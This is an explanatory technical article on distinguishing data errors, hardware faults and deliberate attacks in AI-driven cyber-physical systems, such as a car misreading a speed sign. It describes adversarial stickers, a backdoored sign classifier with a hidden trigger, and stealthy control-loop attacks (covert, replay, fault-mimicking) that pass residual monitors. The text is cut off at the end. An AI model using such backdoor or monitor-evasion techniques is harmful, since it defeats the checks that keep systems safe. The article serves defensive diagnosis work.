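# Telling data errors, system faults and deliberate manipulation apart when AI systems misbehave, and why detection speed matters

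## Three kinds of cause and how they are classified

A cyber-physical system is one in which computers sense and control a physical process, such as a car, a power grid or a water plant. AI models now do part of that work. When such a system behaves unexpectedly, the cause is usually one of three kinds. A data error is a wrong, missing, stale or mislabelled value that enters the system unintentionally. A system fault is an unintended defect or breakdown in the hardware, the software or the physical plant. Deliberate manipulation, or "attack" for short, is intentional interference with inputs, training data, software, hardware or commands. The three kinds need different repairs but can look identical from outside the system.

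In *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, an article for the University of Birmingham, Green describes a car that accelerates because a speck of dust on its camera lens makes the system read a 30 mph sign as 70. Green uses the example as an illustration and cites no accident. In practice, mud splashes, dust and road debris tend to build up on the lens and obscure parts of the view gradually, according to *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a collection of driving images with artificial dirt and scratches.

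A corrupted value in the car's memory could produce the same reading. A neural network consists largely of stored numbers called weights, and a single flipped bit changes one of them. The effect depends on which bit flips. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of a small AI accelerator, cites earlier simulations in which flips in the high-order exponent bits of a weight caused disproportionately large errors in the output. Flips in the least significant bits do less damage but happen more often, according to *AFarePart* (2025), a paper on AI chips for small devices. Most flips would therefore probably go unnoticed, but a rare one could make the car read 30 as 70.

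Someone may also have put a sticker on the sign. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), one plain black or white sticker in the right place made a street-sign classifier give a wrong answer with up to 90% confidence. The researchers used an academic classifier and pasted the stickers onto Street View pictures. Real cars are harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, though an attack worked every time against certain functions. These attacks also aimed to hide a sign from the car rather than change the number it reads.

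The commercial systems in those tests keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed throughout the approach, while one who wants a false sign to register needs to succeed only once. Dust could presumably also cause a misreading by spoiling a single frame.

### The control loop

Whatever the cause, it acts on a loop. Sensors measure the physical process, which engineers call the plant. A data link carries the measurements to an AI model, which interprets them. A controller chooses a command, an actuator such as a brake or a valve carries it out, the plant responds, and the sensors measure the result. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of two decades of research on resilience in cyber-physical systems, writes the loop as three equations, one step of time after another:

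xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ)

Here x is the state of the plant at step k (such as the car's speed and position), u is the command, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, y is the sensor reading and v is the noise in that reading. The controller π uses the target r and x̂, an estimate of x that software computes from past readings and commands. In the road-sign case, the network's output sets r, so an output of 70 makes the target wrong even though everything downstream works as designed.

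Each kind of cause can arise at several points in the system. At the sensor, glare or dirt spoils the reading, pixels die, or an attacker broadcasts false GPS signals. Bulusu describes an attack in which a sound at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and biases its measurements, without any contact with the drone's software. On the data link, messages arrive late or out of order, a driver program crashes, or an intruder injects commands into the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. The model may have learned from an unrepresentative training set, have a corrupted weight, or contain something an attacker planted during training. The controller may still hold settings for a payload the drone no longer carries, run late because another program has overrun its time, or run on altered firmware. At the actuators, motors lose torque and valves stick. An attacker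 can also manipulate the load on the plant, the physical system being controlled.

The equations contain no term for intent. If dust and a sticker lead the network to the same output, r and every command that follows from it are also the same. For this reason, Luca Arnaboldi, a security researcher whom Green interviewed, holds that the hazard is the same whether its cause is accidental or deliberate. Telling the two apart requires finding some other difference in the timing, in a second sensor's readings, or outside the car.

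### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault in computer engineering. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error."

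A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can vanish before it causes a failure, for instance when the program overwrites the bad value before using it. When an error reaches a component's output, that component fails, and its failure becomes an external fault for the next component. The corrupted weight may do nothing for months, until a 30 sign comes into view under the right light and activates it. The numbers inside the network then go wrong (errors), the network outputs 70 (a failure), the controller receives a bad target (for the controller, an external fault), and the car breaks the speed limit, which is the failure that people notice.

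So every fault is also a failure somewhere else, and one can keep asking why, first why the bit flipped and then why the chip lacked protection. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, calls fault a concept that "serves to stop recursion" and says that the cause people name varies with their viewpoint, from the maintenance engineer's to the semiconductor physicist's. People can stop at different causes without being wrong. A repair shop would stop at the memory chip, a chip designer would go on to the missing error correction, and a police officer would want to know whether a person was ultimately responsible.

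*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that fault, error and failure have no consistent meaning across standards. It adopts the definitions of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error, such as a human mistake, comes first and a fault is its manifestation in the software. Avižienis and colleagues put the fault before the error. Bulusu uses "fault" for any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal. Two investigators describing the same incident can therefore use "fault" for different steps in the causal chain.

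In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort faults in cameras, radar and LiDAR (laser ranging) by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which are combinations such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. They point out that only some of these are faults under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics. Environmental interference, including dirt, falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system's limitations even when no part has broken. Possenti and colleagues call them all faults anyway, because they all corrupt what the car perceives.

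### Eight questions about a fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify each fault from eight viewpoints rather than by kind of cause. Two classes per viewpoint would allow 256 combinations, of which they judge 31 likely. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, lists the viewpoints and their classes. The table applies them to the road sign. The classifications are approximate, and one is doubtful.

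| Viewpoint | Classes | Dust on the lens | Corrupted memory value | Sticker on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | development or operational | operational | operational | operational |
| System boundaries | internal or external | external | internal if the chip wore out, external if radiation struck it | external |
| Phenomenological cause | natural or human-made | natural | natural | human-made |
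| Dimension | hardware or software | hardware | hardware | doubtful: neither has changed |
| Objective | malicious or non-malicious | does not apply | does not apply | malicious |
| Intent | deliberate or non-deliberate | does not apply | does not apply | follows from the objective |
| Capability | accidental or incompetence | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |
| Persistence | permanent or transient | until someone cleans the lens | until someone reloads the weights | while the sign is in view |

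Objective and intent are separate viewpoints because people can deliberately do things that turn out to be faults without wishing any harm. An operator may break a procedure to cope with an unforeseen situation, or a designer may leave out a protection to save money. Avižienis and colleagues class these faults as deliberate but non-malicious, and observe that people often recognize them as faults only after a failure. The sticker could belong here too. If a football fan put it on the pole to advertise a club, the act was deliberate but its effect on passing cars was an accident. Capability separates an honest slip from incompetence, though Avižienis and colleagues write that they expect a board of inquiry or a court will have to decide which it was.

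Someone who can observe only the car's behaviour cannot determine most of the answers in the table. Persistence is a partial exception. If the car misreads one sign after another, its lens or memory is the more likely cause, but if every passing car misreads the same sign, the cause is more likely to be the sign. This test works less well for what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive faults, which are design flaws that appear only under rare combinations of conditions. Their symptoms are so similar to those of temporary physical disturbances that the taxonomy puts both in one class, intermittent faults.

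### Intentional and unintentional failures of machine learning

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, classifies machine learning failures first by intent. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome." The sticker counts as an intentional failure, an adversarial example in the physical domain. The dust fits "common corruption", the unintentional failure in which fog, noise, or changes in brightness or contrast degrade image recognition.

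The corrupted memory value has no place in this classification. The definition of an unintentional failure assumes a machine that computes correctly, and none of the six entries covers broken hardware. This gap matters to anyone who runs a physical plant. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two-way split to reliability engineering, with altered road signs among the intentional failures. It also breaks an AI system down into data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people, which gives the memory chip a place. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, divides the field into hardware failures, malicious manipulation and changes in the environment.

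For each intentional failure, the catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues records whether the attacker violates the usual technical notion of access or authorization. This may be the catalogue's most useful information for an investigator. Seven of the eleven failures involve no such violation. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign doesn't log in to anything, and someone who poisons a public source of training data may be an ordinary user of it. The absence of break-in traces is therefore weak evidence that a misreading was unintentional.

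The catalogue also describes an attack with two stages, one during development and one during use. Researchers built a backdoor into a classifier of US street signs so that it identified stop signs as speed limits when a particular sticker was on the sign. The model performed well on all other inputs. This is a malicious development fault in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, and it lies dormant until its trigger appears. An investigator who found the sticker and looked no further would miss the backdoor in the model.

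### Why the three categories overlap

A single incident can fall under all three headings at the start of this section, because each describes a different aspect of it. "Data error" refers to where the trouble appears, "system fault" to what broke, and "manipulation" to what somebody intended.

*Robust AI* describes a case at Facebook in which a fault in the computing infrastructure occasionally returned a file size of zero for valid files. The software then failed to decompress those files, and entries went missing from the output database. The fault was hard to trace because some computations returned the correct size. The same event was a data error for the people using the database and a system fault for the people running the machines.

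Deliberate manipulation can also cause hardware faults. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a person who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors, which then allow a security breach. A technician who tested the chip at that moment would find real memory errors. *AFarePart* lists memory corruption, transmission noise and intentional manipulation by an attacker as possible sources of the same symptom, flipped bits in stored weights. Possenti and colleagues count pixels permanently damaged by a strong outside light, such as a LiDAR laser, among camera hardware faults. Their scheme has no category for malice, so it would give the same label to a pixel burnt out by a neighbouring car's sensor and one burnt out by a vandal with a laser.

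A data error is a wrong value that nobody intended, and a system fault is a defect that nobody intended, so strictly speaking, nobody can confirm either without ruling out manipulation. Laboratories can routinely show that a memory chip is faulty, but it is much harder to show that nobody made it faulty deliberately. In practice, investigators settle for finding no sign of manipulation.

Proof of an attack does not rule out a fault. Avižienis and colleagues say that an outside influence can cause an error only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the influence do harm. A sticker attack, for example, works because the model gives too much weight to a patch of black or white. Incidents will often involve both an attack and a defect, and the system's owner may have to deal with the defect whatever happens to the attacker.

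Bulusu's review replaces the single list with three separate axes. It classifies every disturbance by its origin (unintentional, adversarial, or a mismatch between the control model and the physical plant), the layer where it first shows, and its effect (a corrupted value, a disturbance of timing, or a model that no longer fits). Dust and false GPS signals both first show at the sensor and corrupt a value. They differ only in origin, since dust is unintentional and false signals are adversarial. This seems the clearest way to put the problem, because a monitoring program has direct access to effects and can often work out the layer, but has no direct access to origin. The three headings remain useful as shorthand, provided nobody assumes that every case fits exactly one of them.

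They also leave out a model's own learned behaviour, which can be the cause even when the inputs are sound, no part has broken and nobody has interfered. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) pointed out early on that a trained network can deviate from what its makers expected even when the code behind it has no bugs.

### Detection, diagnosis and attribution

When an AI system misbehaves, "what happened?" can mean any of three questions, and evidence that is useful for one can be useless for the next. Detection is deciding whether an anomaly is present. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what a model of normal operation predicts, whatever the cause. Diagnosis is deciding which kind of cause produced the anomaly. Attribution is deciding who was responsible, and it arises only if the diagnosis is manipulation.

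Failures in AI models can be hard to detect. *Robust AI* notes that conventional software often crashes or throws an error when it fails, whereas a machine-learning system often fails silently and gives a wrong answer. A camera system that reads a speed limit as 70 raises no alarm by itself. The car needs something to compare the reading with, perhaps a map that gives the limit on that road as 30. A mismatch counts as a detection, but it doesn't show whether the cause is dust, a memory fault, stickers or an out-of-date map.

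A system can also cope with an anomaly that nobody has diagnosed. Cars commonly merge data from several sensors so that a good one compensates for a bad one. Possenti and colleagues point out that this can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is faulty or what is wrong with it. The car keeps driving safely for the moment, but its owner doesn't know that a sensor is faulty.

In the older dependability literature, diagnosis means identifying the cause of an error by location and type. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* defines it this way and uses "isolation" for the next step, cutting the faulty component off from the rest of the system. But control engineers use "isolation" for working out which fault has occurred, which is part of diagnosis.

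To diagnose the misread sign, an investigator could start by wiping the lens and driving past again, and by comparing the weights in memory with the manufacturer's copy. A mismatch in the weights would be strong evidence of where the problem is, but weak evidence of what type of cause produced it. Siva Kumar and colleagues report a model in a public repository whose hash, a short fingerprint of the file, did not match the published one. They take the mismatch to indicate tampering. They may well be right, but a damaged file or a careless update would also produce a mismatch. In the same repository, 22 models had no hash, so nobody could have checked them this way.

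Attribution needs a different kind of evidence, most of it from outside the control loop, such as access records, witnesses or a motive. There may be no access record for the sticker, because the person who put it there never touched the car.

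## What control theory says about separating faults from attacks

A program that monitors a plant has only the commands sent to the plant and the measurements that come back. Control engineers have worked out fairly precisely how much this data reveals about the cause of an anomaly, at least for plants that obey simple equations. It depends on the directions in which each cause can push the plant and on where the monitor sits in the control loop.

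### The observer and the residual

Most of the theory uses a linear version of the control loop's equations:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

As before, x is the state of the plant, u the command, y the sensor reading, w a disturbance and v noise. A, B and C are matrices, or tables of fixed numbers. A describes how the plant moves by itself, B how strongly each command affects each part of the state, and C which parts of the state the sensors measure. "Linear" means that effects add up, so doubling a command doubles its effect, and a gust of wind has the same effect whatever the controller is doing.

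An observer is a program that runs these equations alongside the real plant. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, write it as

x̂ₖ₊₁ = Ax̂ₖ + Buₖ + L(yₖ − ŷₖ)

where x̂ is the estimated state and ŷ the reading that the observer predicts. The difference yₖ − ŷₖ is the residual, and the matrix L sets how far each residual corrects the estimate. Suppose the model of a water tank predicts that a pump will raise the level by 2 cm in the next minute, and the gauge then shows a rise of 1 cm. The residual is −1 cm.

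Noise keeps the residual from being exactly zero, so a monitor raises an alarm only when the residual is too large for noise to be a likely explanation. Xue and colleagues square the residual, divide it by its normal variance and compare the result with a threshold. With one sensor and a threshold of 6.63, noise alone would set off the alarm 1% of the time. A monitor that takes ten readings a second would then raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. A practical monitor has to use a higher threshold or combine several readings, which delays detection.

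The alarm detects a problem but doesn't identify its cause, because a leak, a worn pump and a forged command to slow the pump would all leave the tank 1 cm short. Diagnosis requires more than the size of the residual, and the obvious candidate is its direction.

### Comparing directions

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, built a test on this idea. They add an unknown disturbance η to the plant's equation, in continuous time:

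dx/dt = Ax + Bu + η

An attacker who tampers with the commands adds α to u, so the disturbance is η = Bα. A fault of size f produces η = Ef, where the columns of E describe how each expected fault pushes the state. Roy and Dey suggest that engineers obtain E from failure mode and effects analysis, a standard exercise in which they list how each part can fail and what would follow. The range of B is the set of all disturbances that attacks can produce, and the range of E is the set of all disturbances that faults can produce. With one actuator and one kind of fault, each range is a straight line through the origin.

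The first step is to estimate η. Roy and Dey use a sliding-mode observer, which closes the gap between the predicted and measured state with a correction whose strength does not depend on the size of the gap. Once the gap has closed, the average correction needed to keep it closed must equal the disturbance, and a filter smooths the correction into an estimate. The second step is to compute a score:

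M(η) = (distance from η to the range of B) − (distance from η to the range of E)

A positive score means the disturbance is closer to the faults, and a negative score means it is closer to the attacks. At zero, the test cannot tell faults from attacks.

The simulated plant has two state variables, with B = (3, 2) setting the attack line and E = (2, 5) setting the fault line. The distance from a point (a, b) to the line through the origin and (c, d) is |ad − bc| / √(c² + d²). A disturbance of (2, 5) is on the fault line and |2×2 − 5×3| / √13 = 3.05 from the attack line, so its score is +3.05, which indicates a fault. A disturbance of (3, 2) is on the attack line and |3×5 − 2×2| / √29 = 2.04 from the fault line, so its score is −2.04, which indicates an attack. The table adds two less clear-cut cases.

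| Disturbance | Distance to attack line | Distance to fault line | Score | Reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 | fault |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | attack |
| (4, 5) | 1.94 | 1.86 | +0.08 | fault, barely |
| (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.93 | −0.37 | attack |

The score classifies the disturbance (1, 0) even though neither cause in the model could produce it. For example, it would label a gust of wind that pushed only the first state variable as an attack. Checking that the smaller of the two distances is close to zero before relying on the sign would help catch such cases.

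In Roy and Dey's simulation of a slowly growing fault, the score was zero or negative for the first 0.2 seconds, so the monitor gave either no verdict or the wrong one. They attribute this delay to the time the observer took to converge from an arbitrary starting estimate. An observer on a running plant would normally have converged before the fault began, so 0.2 seconds may overstate the delay. But the smoothing filter had a time constant of 0.1, so some lag would probably remain after any sudden change.

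The test also depends on generous assumptions: that the sensors report the whole state, that nobody tampers with them, that the disturbance has a known upper limit, and that a fault and an attack never occur together.

### When an attack can imitate a fault

The score works in this example because the two lines are about 34 degrees apart. Suppose the plant had a second actuator that pushed only the second state variable, in the direction (0, 1). An attacker who controlled both actuators could apply 0.67 units of the first and 3.67 of the second to produce (2, 5), the same disturbance as the fault.

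If B has as many independent columns as the state has variables, its range is the whole space. Every fault Ef then equals Bα for some α, so an attacker can imitate any fault. The distance to the range of B is always zero, so M equals minus the distance to the range of E. M is therefore exactly zero for real faults and never positive, so the test can no longer return the verdict "fault".

Partial overlap begins much earlier. If attackers can push in p independent directions and faults in q, and the state has n variables, the two ranges share at least p + q − n dimensions whenever that number is positive. A plant with ten state variables, six actuators and six kinds of fault has at least two dimensions of overlap. Imitation becomes easier with more actuators or a more complete list of faults.

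Roy and Dey call such attacks fault-mimicking and give the formula α = B†Ef, where B† is a generalized inverse of B. The formula always yields an α, but the imitation is exact only if Ef lies in the range of B. In their example, a fault of size 1 gives α = 1.23, which pushes the plant by (3.69, 2.46). That is the closest the attacker can get to the fault's effect with one actuator, but it still lies on the attack line and is identified as an attack.

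The test can also mistake a fault for an attack. Suppose an actuator sticks and delivers a constant amount c, whatever the controller commands. The unknown disturbance is then B(c − u), which lies in the range of B, so the test classifies the fault as an attack. Roy and Dey's simulated attack, which steers both state variables to 1, has the same form. With their numbers, the attack signal is α = 10 − u, so the actuator receives a constant 10 regardless of the controller. An actuator stuck at 10 would produce the same disturbance at every moment, so no analysis of the plant's motion could separate the two.

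Engineers could add the stuck actuator to the list of faults in E. The ranges would then overlap and the score would be zero, which is inconclusive but not misleading. Without that change, a negative score means only that the problem entered through the command channel. It doesn't show whether anyone caused it deliberately.

In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) represent component failures and attacks by the same unknown inputs. In their water network, these include leaks, changes in demand, failed pumps and tampering. They use "identification" to mean determining which channels the unknown input enters through.

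Even identifying the affected channels is sometimes impossible, because two different sets of channels can explain the same measurements. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an unidentifiable attack on k channels exists exactly when an undetectable attack exists on at most 2k channels. This is because, in a linear system, the difference between two explanations that fit the data equally well is itself a possible disturbance. It involves at most 2k channels and leaves no trace in the measurements.

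If two thermometers in one tank drift together in a way that the real temperature could have moved, nobody can tell from the readings, so an undetectable disturbance of two channels exists. By the theorem, a disturbance of one channel can then be unidentifiable. When the two thermometers disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. Adding a third thermometer makes it possible to identify the wrong one, provided only one is wrong.

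Checking a large plant for such ambiguities is laborious because a cautious check has to test every combination of 2k channels. For three corrupted channels out of 100, that means about 1.2 billion combinations. The theorem also assumes a worst-case attacker who knows all the matrices and the full state of the plant at all times. It establishes what a monitor cannot rule out, but most real attackers would presumably know far less.

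### Attacks that pass the consistency check

A monitor beside the controller checks whether the commands the controller sent and the measurements it received are consistent with the plant's equations. Any consistent pair passes, even a false one, so an attacker who knows the equations can stay hidden by keeping the pair consistent.

Control engineers distinguish several such stealthy attacks. In a zero-dynamics attack, false commands drive an internal motion of the plant that the sensors do not pick up. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and removes the effect of the change from the readings before they reach the controller. In a replay attack, the attacker sends the controller old recordings of normal operation. Xue and colleagues group all three as "kernel attacks", after the mathematical term for the set of inputs that a linear function maps to zero. Here that function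 computes the residual.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines an undetectable attack as one that leaves the monitor with the same data it would have received without the attack. No analysis of those data, however clever, can reveal such an attack. However, the attacker needs a good model of the plant and access to the right channels. An attacker with a rough model would probably leave some trace.

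Operators can try to make attacks distinguishable by injecting a small test signal that the attacker doesn't know and looking for its effect in the readings. This exposes a replay attack, because old recordings contain no response to a new signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it does not remove the general limit. Effects add up in a linear system, so the test signal only adds its own response to the readings, and a well-hidden attack stays as hidden as it was. They conclude that replay attacks are not the worst case. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) points out that test signals can also confuse the diagnosis, since one earlier scheme, which periodically modulates the control input, can mistake a fault for an attack.

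### One detector at each end of the link

Xue and colleagues use an attack's stealth to distinguish it from a fault. A fault does nothing to keep the controller's data consistent, so it usually disturbs the ordinary residual. A stealthy attack leaves that residual unchanged but has to disturb something else, which they look for with a second detector at the plant's end of the communication link.

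The detector beside the controller is the usual observer. The detector beside the plant contains a copy of the controller. It takes the true readings directly from the sensors, works out which command the controller should send, and compares it with the command that arrives over the link.

Suppose a part of the plant breaks. The readings change, and the observer beside the controller raises an alarm because they no longer fit the commands. But the controller reacts to the changed readings by its normal rules, and so does the copy beside the plant. The two commands agree and the plant-side detector stays quiet. In a stealthy attack the data at the controller fit together, so the observer there stays quiet, while the command that reaches the plant is not the one that the true readings call for. Their decision rule follows:

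| Detector beside the controller | Detector beside the plant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | quiet | fault |
| quiet | alarm | stealthy attack |
| alarm | alarm | fault and stealthy attack |
| quiet | quiet | neither |

Xue and colleagues simulated this on a linear model of a drone. A covert attack set off only the plant-side detector, a plant fault set off only the controller-side detector, and the two together set off both. They also show that an attack cannot evade both detectors if its signals are chosen independently of the plant's data. To do so, it would have to satisfy both the plant's and the controller's equations, and only a signal of zero does that.

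The design assumes that the attacker cannot reach the plant-side detector. It also assumes that the controller's target is zero or follows a fixed pattern, because equipment beside the plant normally has no access to the current target.

An earlier paper, *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), goes further and calls the common view that faults and attacks are hard to separate "less convincing". In its analysis, an attack on the communication link acts like an unannounced change of target. The plant does the wrong thing but still responds to the command it receives exactly as the model predicts, whereas a fault changes the response itself. A computer beside the plant has both the command that arrives and the true reading, so it can separate the two effects.

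Li and colleagues (2026) note, however, that faults, attacks and ordinary disturbances all affect the data in the same way when seen from the control station, where industry often puts its monitoring. Whether the causes can be separated therefore depends partly on where the plant's owner has installed trusted computing.

This seems right, but "attack" in these papers means tampering with the link between controller and plant. The two-detector design improves on Roy and Dey's test by correctly classifying a stuck actuator as a fault, since the right command arrives and the plant doesn't carry it out. But it would also report a fault if a saboteur had jammed the actuator by hand. A defective network card that garbled commands would set off the plant-side detector and be classified as an attack. An attack on the readings that made no attempt at stealth would set off both detectors and be mistaken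 for a fault. The two detectors locate the problem more precisely than a single residual can, but they don't detect intent.

An attacker can also fake a fault. Li and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker changing readings and commands so that the changes cancel out in the plant but leave the data at the control station inconsistent. The plant runs normally, but the fault alarms go off. The decision rule in the table would classify this as a plain fault. Li and colleagues warn that many false alarms could cut production, and that control could get worse if the system automatically compensates for a fault that isn't there.

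### Faults and attacks at the same time

Roy and Dey exclude cases where a fault and an attack occur together. The two-detector design by Xue and colleagues allows for them, but it fails in one notable case. When they simulated a plant fault during a replay attack, only the plant-side detector responded, because the old recordings reaching the controller-side detector contained no sign of the new fault. An operator who followed the rule would conclude that there was an attack but no fault. Xue and colleagues suggest combining their design with test signals but leave this to later work.

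In *Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Keliris and colleagues study replay attacks and sensor faults that affect the same channel. The direction of the disturbance can't distinguish the two, so they use its shape over time. During a replay, the gap between the recorded and true readings follows a curve determined by the plant's matrix A, whereas a biased sensor is off by a constant amount. Their method runs an estimator for each cause and rules out the cause whose estimator fails to fit. This separates a replay from a constant bias, but an attacker who added a constant to the readings would look like a biased sensor.

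The method does not work if the sensor fault begins during the replay. Zhang and colleagues consider this very improbable because a replay lasts only a short time, which is reasonable if the fault and the replay are unrelated. But they also note that a replay can hide other attacks, and they count Stuxnet, the attack on Iranian nuclear facilities, as an attack of this type. Someone who replays normal readings to conceal damage is likely to be causing faults at the same time.

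Taheri and colleagues address causes that occur simultaneously. They place matching filters at both ends of the link and send the controller-side estimate to the plant. The difference between the two estimates responds only to attacks. Further detectors beside the plant combine this difference with the local measurements, aiming to produce a separate residual for each of four causes: sensor attacks, actuator attacks, sensor faults and actuator faults. Unlike many schemes, theirs tolerates some tampering with the channels that connect the filters, provided the attacker does not control all of them. Engineers must also know beforehand where each kind of fault and attack enters the equations.

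### What changes with a neural network in the loop

These results mostly assume linear dynamics and known matrices. How badly a neural network upsets them depends on its place in the loop.

In the road-sign case, the network only sets the target speed. When it misreads the sign, commands and measurements are still consistent, so the ordinary residual stays normal while the car speeds. The plant-side detector doesn't obviously help either, because it needs the target speed, which changes all the time in a self-driving car.

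Engineers could run a second copy of the network and compare the outputs. If one copy had a corrupted weight, the two might disagree. But dust or a sticker would be in the image both copies receive, and both would presumably read 70. Duplication could therefore help separate a memory fault from a bad image, but not an accidental bad image from a deliberate one.

In other systems the network chooses the commands itself. If the observer receives a bad command from the network as its input, it predicts the plant's response correctly and produces no residual. If the monitor instead compares the command with that of a trusted backup controller, the difference enters the plant through B, so Roy and Dey's score would classify it as an attack, whether the cause was a sticker, dust, a flipped bit or something the network had learned. Listing the network's faults in E would not solve this, because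 those faults push the plant in the same directions as the network's commands.

Engineers can approximate a nonlinear plant by a linear one near a given operating point, such as a car at a steady 30 mph, but B and E change when the operating point does, and so does the angle between their lines. In Roy and Dey's example, where the angle is 34 degrees, an error in the estimated disturbance would have to reach about 30% of the disturbance's size to make a fault look like an attack. At 5 degrees, an error of about 4% would be enough.

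*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) uses angles of this kind to determine which faults in a nonlinear plant are separable. It estimates the faults with neural networks whose last layers adapt while the plant runs. It addresses actuator and sensor faults, but not attacks.

Detection extends to nonlinear systems better than diagnosis does. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions, a residual can reveal one class of stealthy attack on a nonlinear plant even if the model is inexact. The paper does not consider faults, so its proof does not help distinguish them from attacks.

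Messina and Durand, in *Lyapunov-Based Cyberattack Detection for Distinguishing Between Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, examine how far a nonlinear detection scheme can diagnose attacks. Their monitor compares redundant estimates of the plant's state with each other and checks a prediction of the state against the next estimate. If at least one estimator is free of false data, and some further conditions hold, the plant stays within its safe region until the monitor detects the attack. If the estimates disagree too much, at least one sensor is under attack. If they agree but the prediction is wrong, at least one actuator is under attack. If both checks fail, there is a sensor attack and possibly an actuator attack too. Messina and Durand describe the scenarios in which this diagnosis works as restrictive. They also don't consider faults, and a broken sensor could presumably make the estimates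 disagree just as a falsified reading does.

Strongly nonlinear behaviour can make attacks harder to detect. To avoid false alarms, a monitor's threshold must allow for the largest prediction error that could arise without an attack. The bound on that error grows exponentially with the time between checks, at a rate set by how strongly the plant can amplify small differences in its state. With one second between checks, an initial error can grow by a factor of 2.7 at a rate of 1 per second, and by a factor of 148 at a rate of 5 per second. At the higher rate, the threshold would be so loose that a large attack could go undetected. If the monitored system includes a neural network, the network's sensitivity to small changes in input can raise this rate.

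Xue and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work and propose learning the dynamics from data. Like classifiers trained on labelled faults and attacks, this approach would remove the need to write down the matrices, but the learned model's errors would also appear in the residual.

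## How fast detection can be and how fast it must be

Even where a fault and an attack push a plant in different directions, noise hides the difference at first, so a monitor has to collect readings until it shows. Statisticians have worked out roughly how many readings this takes. An anomaly can become obvious within seconds while its cause stays uncertain for far longer, and a moving car may have to respond before the cause is known.

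### The CUSUM procedure

Suppose a residual averages zero in normal operation, with noise of variance 1, and a fault raises the average to 1. A single reading is weak evidence of the fault, because noise alone exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. To limit false alarms to one in 10,000 readings, a monitor could raise an alarm only when a reading exceeds 3.7, but after the fault only about one reading in 300 would do so. This method, the Shewhart chart, is among the oldest in industrial quality control. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe its weakness as a loss of information, since it ignores all earlier readings.

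The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the evidence up. The monitor gives each new reading a score: the logarithm of how probable the reading would be after the change, divided by how probable it would be before. For a shift from 0 to 1, the score of a reading x works out as x − 0.5, so it is positive when the reading fits the fault better than normal operation. The monitor adds the score to a running total W and sets W back to zero whenever it would fall below:

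Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + xₙ − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The table follows seven invented readings, with the fault beginning at the fourth.

| Reading | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.4 (fault begins) | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | +0.4 | 2.5 |

Without the reset, hours of normal operation would build up a large negative total, and the evidence of a fault would have to cancel it first.

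The average score after the change is I, the information that each sample carries. (Its technical name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) With unit-variance noise and a shift of size m, I equals m²/2, which is 0.5 here. A total that climbs by I per reading takes about b/I readings to reach b. The choice of b depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. If γ is the mean time between false alarms, counted in readings, then setting b to the natural logarithm of γ keeps false alarms at least that far apart on average, and the worst-case delay is about

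log(γ) / I

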